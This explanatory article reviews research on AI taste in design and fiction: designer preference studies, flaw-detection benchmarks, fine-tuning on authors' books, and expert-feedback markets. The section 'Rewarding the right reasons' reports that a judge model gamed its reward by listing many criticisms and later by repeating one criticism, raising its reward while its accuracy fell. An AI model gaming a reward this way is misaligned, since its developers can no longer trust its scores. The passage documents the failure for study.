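
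Other rules are closer to design conventions. Gaps between elements should be multiples of 8 pixels (4 and 12 are also allowed), and lines should have at most 85 characters. Another rule gives about 60 per cent of the page to a main colour, 30 per cent to secondary colours and 10 per cent to accents. A program can check this almost as easily as contrast, but a concert poster that is 90 per cent orange may be better for breaking the rule. The designers wrote their rules for business software, where unusual designs are less welcome.

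Designers can disagree even about qualities that have checkable rules. In the Human Creativity Benchmark, professionals agreed more about legibility than about aesthetic direction. But when Deng and colleagues had designers rate finished web pages, agreement (alpha) was only 0.33 for both typography and colour, which have many checkable rules, and 0.43 for layout. Most finished pages may already follow the basic rules, which would leave raters to judge the rest by preference.

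### Twenty people, 600 pairs of screens

*DesignPref* (Peng, Bigham and Wu, 2025) studied people's preferences between mobile screens generated by GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each of 100 screens had four versions, giving six pairs per screen and 600 in all. Twenty people each judged all 600 pairs, choosing the better version and rating it slightly or much better.

Two people picked the same winner 62.4 per cent of the time, with an alpha of 0.25. They agreed on both the winner and the strength of the preference only 38.6 per cent of the time, partly because people used the scale differently. One person chose "much better" in about 0.2 per cent of pairs and another in 94 per cent.

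| Type of screen | How often two people agreed |
|---|---|
| Forms | 72% |
| Lists, diallers and search | 66–68% |
| Terms pages, cameras, media players and logins | 54–57% |

Peng and colleagues suggest that people agree more about structured screens with a clear main action. That fits forms and search pages but not login screens, which are also short forms with one obvious button. The 100 screens covered 20 types, or about five each, so a few odd designs could easily have changed these figures.

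Thirteen of the participants then explained their choices on 106 pairs that had split the group almost evenly. GPT-5 sorted their 1,378 explanations and found four recurring trade-offs:

- a calm screen with few options, or a dense one that shows more at once
- a light theme that feels trustworthy, or a dark one that feels premium
- decorative pictures that add warmth, or a plain layout that keeps attention on the task
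- one prominent button, or many visible features

These look like differences in taste rather than mistakes, and a later analysis supports that reading. Peng, Bigham and Wu (2026), in *Efficient Personalization of Generative User Interfaces*, split the explanations into two halves covering different screens. People who stressed readability over visual polish in one half tended strongly to do so in the other (a correlation of 0.92). The correlation was 0.53 for light versus dark themes. These figures rest on 7 to 13 people, and the researchers drew the list of words they used to identify preferences from the same explanations. Participants also kept 92.7 per cent of their original choices when they wrote the explanations, but they could see their earlier choices.

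It is less clear that the people who disagreed were experts. The 2025 paper describes them as professional designers with at least a year's experience. The 2026 paper reports the same judgements but describes the group as ranging from students who had taken an introductory design course to people with design-related jobs.

### One person's labels against everyone's

Peng and colleagues used the judgements to train UIClip, a small model that scores screenshots. For each person, they trained a version on 360 of that person's choices and tested it on another 120. They also trained a shared version on all 20 people's choices.

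| Training labels | Correct winner | Correct winner and strength |
|---|---|---|
| None from this study | 55.07% | 23.97% |
| 360 from the person tested | 60.16% | 34.37% |
| 360 drawn from everyone | 56.73% | 32.77% |
| 7,200 from everyone | 57.45% | 41.23% |

The personal models used a twentieth as many labels as the shared model and picked the winner more often, but the shared model was better at predicting how strong the preference was.

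The 7,200 labels were 20 people's opinions of the same 360 pairs, so the shared model learned from no more screens than the personal ones did. More opinions about the same screens added little, but this doesn't establish that a few hundred of one person's verdicts are worth more than thousands from a crowd, because the experiment didn't test how much a model would gain from 7,200 judgements of different screens.

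The lead of 2.7 points is also small, at about 65 of the 2,400 test judgements. None of these models predicted a participant's choices as well as another participant would have, since two participants agreed 62.4 per cent of the time. A model that always predicted the group's majority choice would have done better still, at about 70 per cent. The 2026 paper reports that the majority agreed with 66.9 per cent of slight preferences and 77.7 per cent of strong ones. The shared model therefore scored only 57 per cent mostly because it failed to learn what these people had in common.

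One person's labels are at least cheap. Making 600 judgements took about 90 minutes according to the 2025 paper, and two and a half to four hours according to the 2026 paper. At the study's rate of $15.55 an hour, 360 labels would cost between $14 and $37, and the cost would be manageable even at a senior designer's rates. But the shortage of labels isn't the only problem, because a model that picks the wrong screen four times in ten isn't much use to the designer.

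### Eight questions for a new user

In 2026, Peng and colleagues tried to predict a new user's preferences from only eight choices, which take two or three minutes. Their method treats the new user as a weighted blend of the earlier participants. Suppose there are three earlier participants, each with a weight of one third. The new user picks a dark screen over a light one, and the method estimates that the three had a 90, 60 and 30 per cent chance of making the same choice. Their weights then become 50, 33 and 17 per cent. The method chooses each pair of screens to narrow down these weights as much as possible, so it avoids pairs that everyone would judge alike.

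To predict a choice between two new screens, the method finds the 100 most similar pairs in its collection and averages the earlier participants' verdicts on them, using the new user's weights. The researchers tested the method by treating each of the 20 participants in turn as the new user.

| Method | Correct winner |
|---|---|
| UIClip, without these judgements | 56.46% |
| Blend of earlier participants, no answers from the new user | 61.12% |
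| The same, after eight answers | 62.05% |
| GPT-5.2 with the same eight answers in its prompt | 56.78% |

Other people's labels raised accuracy by 4.7 points, and the new user's own eight answers added 0.9. In the earlier experiment, 360 personal labels had raised UIClip's accuracy by 5.1 points. So once the researchers had a better way of using other people's labels, those labels were nearly as useful as one person's own.

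The method also did well with 12 new people, who first described their preferences in writing and answered the eight questions. GPT-5.2 then used the written descriptions to generate 16 versions of each of 20 new screens, and the method picked one version of each. Its picks won 60.4 per cent of blind comparisons with the alternatives, compared with 50.9 per cent when GPT-5.2 picked from the same versions using the written descriptions.

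This is a good result for so little effort from the user, but the method may have won mainly by capturing what people in general like, with little help from personalisation. The eight answers had added less than a point in the earlier test, and the study didn't include a comparison with picks made using equal weights, before the user gave any answers. The written descriptions were also an imperfect guide, since some people who said they liked minimal screens chose denser ones when the extra information made browsing easier.

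### Flaws added on purpose

Researchers can avoid much of this disagreement by damaging a good design and asking a model to find the damage. *Can Vision-Language Models Assess Graphic Design Aesthetics?* (An, Sun and colleagues, 2026) did this with professional templates for posters and similar work. A program made one to three random changes to each template, such as moving a heading, swapping a font or altering a colour. Some changes do no harm, so people then voted on whether each altered design had a flaw.

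Their benchmark, AesEval-Bench, has twelve criteria in four groups:

- layout: balance, layering, white space and alignment
- colour: harmony, contrast, appeal and psychology
- type: legibility and hierarchy
- graphics: quality and relevance

For each criterion, a model says whether the design has a flaw, picks the flawed region from four options (one of them "none"), and draws a box around it. GPT-5 did best, with 72.5 per cent on the yes-or-no question and 69.9 per cent on choosing a region, but its boxes were poor. Each box's score is the area it shares with the correct box divided by the total area the two boxes cover. GPT-5 averaged 0.20, while a box of the right size that is off by half its width scores 0.33.

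Extended reasoning gave no clear advantage, much as in judging fiction. On the yes-or-no question, the reasoning models o3 and o1 scored 71.1 and 67.1 per cent, while GPT-4o, which doesn't use extended reasoning, scored 70.3. However, the highest score came from GPT-5, which An and colleagues list among the models without reasoning, although its standard version does reason.

Some of the published figures must also be wrong. Each of o3's twelve scores for drawing boxes is exactly 0.1 lower than another model's corresponding score for choosing regions, and one retrained model has the same twelve box scores as GPT-5. Small differences between models in this study therefore mean little.

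An and colleagues then trained a Qwen model with 7 billion weights on 30,000 questions and answers about damaged designs. In the fullest version, each answer came with an explanation that included the coordinates of a region and described how the region affected the criterion, for example by weakening the text hierarchy.

| Training | Is there a flaw? | Which region? | Box overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
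| None | 63.9% | 58.0% | 0.05 |
| Answers only | 65.8% | 58.0% | 0.08 |
| Answers with explanations tied to regions | 69.9% | 60.7% | 0.22 |

Linking each criterion to a place on the page produced most of the gain. This is plausible because "the hierarchy is weak" is hard to learn from unless the model can connect it with a particular heading. But the researchers damaged the training and test designs in the same way, so the model may have learned to recognise these random changes. A test on designs whose flaws came from their designers would be more convincing.

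Spotting an inserted flaw is closer to proofreading than to taste, because the damaged poster has a better original and the remedy is to restore it. A designer with taste should still notice that a heading has shifted to the left, and a model that can't is a poor critic. But choosing between two undamaged posters is a different skill, and An and colleagues say they left out highly subjective qualities such as creativity. A model trained only to find departures from a template might also flag departures that a designer made on purpose.

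### Judging a page and repairing it

Deng and colleagues tested whether a model that can judge a page can also improve one. They collected 1,395 web pages and had professional designers rate them on eight qualities. They then inserted 1,209 flaws into 660 of the pages, such as uneven gaps or a button in the wrong colour. Each model did four tasks:

- rate the original pages
- compare each damaged page with the original, say which was damaged, and name and locate the flaws
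- repair the damaged page by editing its code
- build new pages from written requirements

| Model | Correlation with designers' ratings | Picked the damaged page | Complete diagnosis | Successful repair | New pages, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.56 | 91.1% | 24.7% | 75.6% | 3.13 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.55 | 87.6% | 19.4% | 65.5% | 3.17 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.57 | 83.8% | 15.2% | 57.3% | 3.18 |
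| Grok 4.6 | 0.54 | 81.2% | 2.9% | 70.0% | 3.08 |
| Doubao Seed 2.1 Pro | 0.50 | 79.6% | 4.1% | 45.0% | 2.78 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 0.54 | 79.5% | 9.4% | 54.7% | 3.04 |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 0.57 | 60.8% | 0.9% | 34.2% | 3.09 |

The models differed little in how well they matched the designers' ratings. Qwen3.7-Plus did as well as any of them, yet it was only a little better than chance at telling a damaged page from the original. When Deng and colleagues asked it to rate the damaged pages, it gave 83.5 per cent of them the same overall score as the originals. Many of the flaws were mild, though, and a designer might not change a page's score over one slightly misplaced label either.

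The models repaired far more pages than they fully diagnosed, although people usually find it easier to spot flaws than to fix them. This is partly because the diagnosis test is strict. A model must name every category of flaw on the page and draw an accurate box around each, with no extra boxes. Even Claude Opus 5 did this for only 37 per cent of pages with a single flaw and under 2 per cent of those with four to six. Grok 4.6 fully diagnosed only 2.9 per cent of pages but repaired 70 per cent, so its low diagnosis score probably reflects trouble drawing boxes more than failure to notice the flaws.

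A model can also repair a page without seeing it. If the code sets nine gaps to 16 pixels and one to 23, the odd one out is obvious. Without screenshots, Qwen3.7-Plus's repair rate fell by only one point and Kimi K3's by 3.5 points. Qwen3.8-Max's fell from 54.7 to 25.3 per cent, so it relied much more on the screenshots.

A correct diagnosis still helped with repairs. When Kimi K3 had correctly identified the damaged page and the kinds of flaw, giving it that diagnosis raised its repair rate by 17.2 points. When it had got them wrong, the diagnosis lowered the rate by about the same amount, 17.5 points.

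The scores for new pages are harder to interpret. GPT-5.4 graded them, and its ratings of the original pages had been 0.8 points higher than the designers'. To correct this, the researchers replaced each GPT-5.4 rating with roughly the average score designers had given to pages with that rating. If designers had given an average of 3.6 to the pages GPT-5.4 rated 5, for example, no new page could score above 3.6. Because GPT-5.4 agreed with the designers only moderately, this correction pulls every score towards the middle. The models' scores of around 3 may therefore reflect GPT-5.4's limits as a grader as well as the quality of the pages.

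### Figma's complaint

Sumithra Bhakthavatsalam, Figma's AI research lead, told Fast Company that off-the-shelf models often can't judge design quality reliably. She also said that the amount of reasoning they do, and the delay it causes, don't always match the complexity of the task. Long delays are a problem for a designer making repeated small changes to a menu, for example.

Figma therefore trains models further on its designers' examples, so that they answer faster and with less unnecessary reasoning. It also trains them to produce better and more varied designs, and to understand each customer's design system, which is its set of approved colours, components and spacing. Whether a design follows that system is relatively easy to check, because a program can compare a button with the approved one.

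Figma has a commercial interest in this argument, because customers would have less reason to pay Figma if off-the-shelf models had excellent taste and needed no adjustment. The Decoder's *Figma bets on human judgment at Config 2026* (2026) reports that the company's AI features depend on suppliers such as Anthropic, which are building competing products, and that the cost is reducing its margins. Bhakthavatsalam gives no measurements, but the benchmarks support her first complaint. Her second is plausible, though AesEval-Bench is weak evidence for it.

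### Designers vote on the newest models

Most public design rankings use amateur votes. Design Arena, for example, publishes 23 rankings based on blind votes by internet users (Rozier, *Web design*, 2026). Contra Labs' *Frontier Design Benchmark* (2026) uses votes from professional designers instead. By late 2026, 68 designers had cast 4,311 blind votes comparing designs for 33 real client briefs. The entries for each brief included one by a human designer.

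| Entry | Elo rating | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Gestalt | 1931 | 90% |
| Human designers | 1739 | 74% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 1713 | 73% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 1691 | 73% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 1668 | 70% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1638 | 66% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 1366 | 36% |

By the Elo formula, the human design would beat Claude Fable 5.2's about 54 per cent of the time, but there are too few votes to tell whether that difference is real. Gestalt, a system that Contra labels only as "stealth", would beat the human design about 75 per cent of the time. This result is more believable because Contra earns money from human designers' expertise and so had little reason to want it. But each brief had only one human design, so the result doesn't show that Gestalt would beat the best work designers could do.

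Contra also built a rubric with 35 dimensions, and its scores for the entries have a correlation of 0.94 with the designers' ratings. Deng and colleagues found correlations of only about 0.55, but they used individual pages, which are harder to rank than the average scores for whole systems that Contra compared.

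## Which uses of expert time have improved models most?

An expert can help train a model by writing something for it to imitate, editing its drafts, criticising them, choosing between them or drawing up a rubric. In blind tests with expert readers, the largest improvement so far has come from fine-tuning on finished books. That result is awkward for companies that sell new expert judgements, because the writers had done the expert work before anyone trained a model on it.

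### What $75 buys

In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty and colleagues paid writers $75 for a passage of up to 450 words. They also paid $75 for ten choices between paired passages, with two or three sentences explaining each choice.

A model that trains on a 450-word expert demonstration has to predict each of its roughly 600 word fragments. A choice between two passages conveys at most one bit of information, so ten choices convey at most ten. The demonstration therefore gives the model far more to learn from per dollar, although much of it concerns what the characters are doing rather than why the writing is good. It also contains none of the model's own mistakes, which an expert can penalise when comparing the model's drafts.

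| Material | What a model can learn from it | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Finished work | How a good writer handled every sentence | The rejected drafts and what was wrong with them |
| Edit | Which words to change, and to what | Whether the passage was worth writing |
| Critique | Which qualities decided the verdict | Qualities the critic felt but couldn't describe |
| Pairwise choice | Which of two works the expert prefers | The reason |
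| Rubric | Standards that apply to many works | Merits that nobody thought to list |

Expert edits have worked well for polishing paragraphs, as with the judge trained on professional writers' changes. Expert choices seem to help less when there are few of them. One designer's 360 choices raised a small model's accuracy by only about five percentage points.

### Fifty authors and their imitators

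For the study of copyrighted books, five doctoral students in English literature chose 50 admired authors, including Han Kang, Salman Rushdie and Margaret Atwood. For each author, they prepared a prompt with 20 sample excerpts, a description of the author's style, and a detailed account of what happens in another passage by that author. The prompt asked for a new version of that passage in the author's voice. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro received the same prompts as 28 human writers, nearly all from leading American graduate programmes, who had no time limit.

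The researchers then fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4o for each of 30 living authors. They bought the author's books, cut them into excerpts of 250 to 650 words, and had GPT-4o describe the contents of each excerpt. They then trained each copy to turn the descriptions back into the author's prose, a technique called instruction back-translation. They left the contest passages out of this training.

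The 28 writers were also the expert readers, though none judged their own work. They and 516 general readers with college degrees compared human and machine passages without knowing which was which. They saw only the two passages when judging quality, but also saw the author's original when judging style. Together they made 10,920 judgements.

### Reading the odds ratios

The study reports its results as odds ratios. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. If readers choose the machine's passage 58 times in 100, its odds are 58/42, or 1.38, and the human passage's odds are 42/58, or 0.72. The odds ratio is the first figure divided by the second, or about 1.9. A ratio above 1 means readers chose the machine's passage more often than the human's.

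In a contest between two passages, this ratio is the square of the machine's odds, so it makes preferences look stronger than they are. The share of choices that went to the machine is:

share = √(odds ratio) / (1 + √(odds ratio))

| Readers and question | Prompted models: odds ratio | Machine chosen | Fine-tuned models: odds ratio | Machine chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts, quality | 0.13 | 27% | 1.87 | 58% |
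| Experts, style | 0.16 | 29% | 8.16 | 74% |
| General readers, quality | 1.82 | 57% | 5.42 | 70% |
| General readers, style | 1.06 | 51% | 16.65 | 80% |

General readers chose the machine's writing 2.3 times as often as the human's (70 to 30), though the odds ratio of 5.42 could be misread as meaning more than five times as often. The paper itself describes experts as having a six- to eight-fold preference for human writing over that of prompted models, but they chose the human passage less than three times as often.

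The reversal among experts is still striking. They chose the prompted models' passages only about a quarter of the time, but modestly preferred the fine-tuned models' passages for quality, with a margin of error from about 52 to 63 per cent. Chakrabarty and Dhillon give more lopsided figures for the same comparison: experts preferred the human passage in 82.7 per cent of cases before fine-tuning, and the machine's in 62 per cent after it. These figures may count the majority choice of three readers for each pair, since 82.7 per cent is 124 of the 150 pairs. Taking the majority exaggerates whichever way individual readers lean.

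### What the fine-tuned models had learned

Part of the improvement came from removing bad habits from the prose. Pangram, a commercial detector of AI writing, identified 97 per cent of the prompted models' passages as machine-written but only 3 per cent of the fine-tuned models' passages. Among the prompted passages, experts were less likely to choose those that Pangram rated as more machine-written, while the rating made little difference to general readers' choices. The density of clichés explained about 16 per cent of the link between rating and choice before fine-tuning, and no detectable part of it afterwards.

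How much an author had published made almost no difference. The Decoder's *AI models can mimic famous authors' writing styles* points out that the model trained on Tony Tulathimutte, who has two books, did as well as the one trained on Haruki Murakami, who has many. This fits the idea that fine-tuning selects a style already present in the pretraining data. But even two books, at 50,000 to 80,000 words each, would yield roughly 220 to 360 excerpts of average length, which is more than a handful of examples. Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, found that fine-tuning on authors' books can also make a model reproduce passages it memorised in pretraining. Some of the fluency may therefore come from recall, although the contest passages shared little wording with the originals.

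Fine-tuning a model and generating 100,000 words with it cost between $25 and $276 per author, with a median of $81. The writers in the study would have charged about $25,000 for a manuscript of that length. The median cost doesn't include the work of turning raw passages into a coherent novel, or the years the author spent writing the books. It might also rise. Chakrabarty and colleagues argue that training a model to imitate an author shouldn't count as fair use under copyright law, and if courts agree, developers would have to pay for permission.

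### What the contest didn't test

A prize-winning author had already decided what would happen in each passage, so neither the models nor the human writers had to invent a character or choose which moment to describe. The contest tested how well they could carry out someone else's plan in someone else's voice over about a page.

The human baseline was also weaker than the phrase "expert writers" suggests. The fine-tuned models beat young writers imitating Murakami, not Murakami himself. Those writers had 20 excerpts to study, while each model had been trained on this same exercise using everything its author had published. A writer who had spent months imitating one author would have been a fairer comparison.

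The study reports that the fine-tuned models' passages won more than half the votes on quality for 28 of the 30 authors. However, general readers cast 63 of the 72 votes, and each model wrote only one passage for the contest. A second passage might have changed the result for many authors.

The models learned only from demonstrations, which is the most important point for anyone paying experts for judgements. The researchers collected thousands of judgements with written reasons and used none of them for training. They also didn't test whether a fine-tuned model could tell its good passages from its bad ones. A model may have learned to write like Annie Ernaux without getting better at recognising which of two pages she would have kept.

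Chakrabarty and Dhillon interviewed 21 of the writers after telling them that they had preferred machine-written passages. Many said they could no longer confidently tell good machine writing from human writing, and some began to question their criteria for good writing. Their blind choices are probably better evidence of what they liked in the writing than the interviews are, because writers who have just learned this have a strong reason to change their minds.

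### Newer models and longer texts

Prompting still seems to fall short with newer models. In *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?* (2026), researchers prompted GPT-5.2, Claude Opus and Gemini 3 Pro to imitate 100 people who write reviews. They then plotted the reviews by style, with similar ones close together. GPT-5.2's reviews mostly lay apart from the human ones. Gemini's came closest, so the researchers checked whether it was reusing the reviewers' own wording.

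*PersonalBench* (2026) compared four methods of imitating 50 authors, including ways of personalising a model without retraining it. An authorship test scored 0.92 at identifying which personalised texts were meant to be by the same author, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. It scored only 0.63 at matching those texts with the author's real writing. The model had produced a distinct voice for each author, but the voices weren't very close to the authors' own. Neither study shows how much fine-tuning would help a newer model.

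The *New York Times* quiz, which Chakrabarty and colleagues cite as independent support, used a version of Claude that was prompted but not fine-tuned. Of the more than 86,000 readers who took it, 54 per cent preferred Claude's passages. That is close to the 57 per cent that general readers gave prompted models in the study, so the quiz supports that finding but is not evidence about fine-tuning.

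The best evidence on longer texts comes from translation. In *AI translation of literary texts is "fine"* (2026), 15 avid readers compared human and machine translations of 8,000-word excerpts, about 30 book pages, from Japanese, Polish and French. They preferred the human translations overall, although they often found the machine translations readable and had trouble identifying them. The quality of the machine translations varied much more within a single book than that of the human ones. A 450-word contest could easily miss this variation, because its single page might be a good one. Translation also starts from a finished plot and cast, so writing 30 original pages would be harder for a model.

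### A judge that explains itself

If verdicts are expensive, a developer can try to learn more from each one. Two papers from January 2026, both co-written by researchers at Alibaba, describe different ways of doing this.

*Rewarding Creativity* first trained its judge on the 1,400 or so analyses by Gemini 2.5 Pro that matched screenwriters' choices. It then used reinforcement learning on the rest of the screenwriters' 4,000 pairs, along with pairs on which several leading models agreed. The judge wrote several analyses of each pair and earned +1 for each right choice and −1 for each wrong one. This reward was multiplied by 1.5 if the judge was confidently wrong or hesitantly right, and halved if it was confidently right, so that training concentrated on what the judge was still getting wrong or was unsure about. Its agreement with the screenwriters rose from 63.1 to 68.3 per cent, compared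 with 60.0 per cent for Gemini.

The researchers then used this judge to train a writer, a model with 72 billion weights that had already learned from about 5,000 passages of published novels. For each request, the writer produced a group of story continuations, and the program picked one at random as a reference. The judge compared the others with it, and each earned +1 for a win or −1 for a loss. Human annotators compared the results on 300 new requests:

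| Trained writer against | Won | Tied | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same model before reinforcement learning | 72.4% | 10.1% | 17.5% |
| The model after standard training with a score-only judge | 66.8% | 12.3% | 20.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 59.1% | 15.5% | 25.4% |

This is some of the best evidence that verdicts can improve a model that has already learned from good books, particularly because people judged the stories. It also shows that a judge can be useful for training even if its choices differ from experts' choices on nearly a third of pairs. At $7.50 each, 4,000 choices would cost $30,000, less than a tenth of the earlier estimate for having an expert read every response in a training run.

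It is less clear how much the screenwriters contributed. The score-only judge had barely beaten chance at predicting their choices, so a writer trained on its scores was an easy opponent. The paper's main text also says screenwriters labelled the 4,000 pairs, but an appendix says the preference data came from language models. It would help to compare the paper's writer with one trained the same way but with Gemini or Claude as its judge. If that one did nearly as well, the screenwriters' time would have added little. Like the imitators of famous authors, the paper's writer also didn't have to think of a story, because each request included character profiles, the plot so far and an outline of what should happen next.

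### Rewarding the right reasons

A judge choosing between two answers can be right by luck. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared judges' reasons with critiques that people had written of the same answers. When the judges picked the right answer, their reasons were flawed 26 per cent of the time for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 34 per cent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 44 per cent for one small judge. In one example, a judge picked the better of two answers about the French Revolution, but praised its structure and called both answers accurate. The human critic had preferred it because the other answer got the history wrong.

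Wang and colleagues therefore gave the judge a bonus for finding the same main points as the human critic:

- wrong choice: 0
- right choice: 1
- right choice for matching reasons: 1 + λ, where λ is a number between 0 and 1

To decide whether the reasons match, GPT-5 mini extracts the main points from both critiques and calculates an F1 score:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of the judge's points that the human also made, and recall is the share of the human's points that the judge found. The judge gets the bonus if F1 is above 0.5. Suppose the human critic names two faults. A judge that names both, along with two others, has a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 1, so its F1 is 0.67 and it earns the bonus. A judge that lists 20 faults, including both of the critic's, has a precision of 0.1 and a recall of 1, so its F1 is 0.18 and it earns no bonus.

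The researchers had first rewarded the judge for recall alone, and it learned to write a huge number of criticisms so that some would match. Its reward rose while its results on other tests got worse. Switching to F1 stopped that, but in longer training runs the judge learned to repeat the same criticism until its answers became extremely long. Its reward for good reasons rose while its choices became less accurate. The researchers then told the model that compares the critiques to check for repetition first. Human critiques may be richer than bare choices, but a judge can still learn to game the reward when a model scores the match.

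Because written critiques are expensive, Wang and colleagues also trained another model to predict the bonus for pairs without critiques. They kept updating this model during training because its predictions became less accurate as the judge's style changed.

The effect on judging fiction was small. These are the results for a judge with 7 billion weights:

| Test | Agreement without the bonus | Agreement with the bonus |
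|---|---|---|
| *LitBench* | 65.4% | 65.8% |
| Arena votes on writing | 53.1% | 54.2% |
| WritingPreferenceBench | 53.3% | 55.2% |

The paper reports an average of 64.8 per cent across its seven tests for the judge trained with the bonus, compared with 61.6 without it. But the seven scores listed for that judge average 63.4, so the true gain is about two points instead of three. The critiques came from HelpSteer3, a collection of answers to many kinds of request, and may have taught the judge little about fiction. They did make its criticism less bland. A judge trained without them relied on words such as "comprehensive" and "clear", while the judge trained with them used "incorrect" and "unusable" more often and had nearly three times as many different verbs and adjectives. Experienced editors' critiques of short stories might help more, and researchers could use the same method to find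 out.

### How laboratories buy taste

Laboratories buy most of this material from specialist companies. Nick Heiner, Surge's head of reinforcement learning environments, told Fast Company that the main method is still to have experienced people compare outputs and comment on them. Surge can also have one group of experts do the work and another review it, and can demote reviewers who do poorly. Someone has to choose the experts, write their instructions and decide whose opinions count most. Heiner says the result therefore reflects the taste of the people who run the project as well as the experts' taste.

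Contra has a network of more than 1.7 million creative workers and set up Contra Labs in 2026 to sell their feedback to AI developers. At its rates of about $50 to $250 an hour, an expert who made ten comparisons an hour would cost $5 to $25 per comparison. Staff at the architecture firm Henning Larsen give Krea feedback on its images and receive tools built for their own work in return.

Taste Labs, a newer company, has raised $18.5 million. AI Engineer's *Ending AI Slop* (2026), an account of a talk by its founder, Thais Castello Branco, says it works with over a thousand experts. The company first divides a task into parts. For a web page that has to suit a client's brand, a program can check the colours and spacing against the brand's rules, which leaves the experts to judge whether the page is good.

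Taste Labs wants each critique to be specific and to point to a particular part of the work. For a web page, an expert might note that the heading starts to the left of the text below it, and the record would point to the code that produces the heading. This should help with credit assignment, much as linking criticisms to regions of a poster helped a model find flaws. The company looks for a mistake when two designers disagree about alignment, but keeps both opinions when they disagree about style. Castello Branco proposes storing each person's preferences with their verdicts so that a model doesn't learn a blend that suits neither of them.

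These are sensible answers to problems in the published experiments, but the talk includes no measurements of how well they work. Castello Branco recommends a small amount of excellent data over a large amount of noisy data, and admits that her company, which works with leading laboratories, doesn't always learn how a particular batch of data affected a model. The laboratories can find out more easily, but they have little reason to tell competitors which experts were worth paying, so the most expensive uses of expert time may be the ones with the least public evidence.

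### Two forecasts

Edwin Chen of Surge predicts that models will soon have taste, based on their progress so far. He argues that creativity and other supposedly human qualities keep turning out to be patterns that models can learn, and that models improve at all of them every few months. Chen has a financial interest in this forecast, because laboratories will pay more for Surge's data if they believe it can teach taste.

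On Surge AI's own *Hemingway-bench*, professional writers had ranked Claude Fable 5 first by August 2026, with a rating of 1118, and Gemini 3.6 Flash second, with 1075. These ratings compare models only with one another, not with good novelists, so they can't settle the matter.

Ben Huffman of Contra thinks models will never have taste. He accepts that experts' preferences can improve models' output, but says models can't make anything truly new and resonant because "they just don't have a pulse". His forecast also suits his business, since he expects evaluating AI's creative work to become a huge job category, and Contra would supply the workers for as long as models needed them. Chen's forecast poses little threat to experts' jobs either, because Heiner expects that people will always have to tell models what they want.

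Huffman also says that models can't make competitive creative work, but the evidence is already against him. Expert readers chose the fine-tuned models' passages slightly more often than the human ones, and in Contra's own ranking, designers preferred the work of an unnamed AI system to that of human designers. His claim about originality is harder to test, because he would expect a model to do well at imitating Murakami from a summary of a Murakami scene. Chen's forecast also needs a harder test, in which a model chooses its own subject and style, writes at least a full-length story, and is judged blind against writers who are also working in their own voices.
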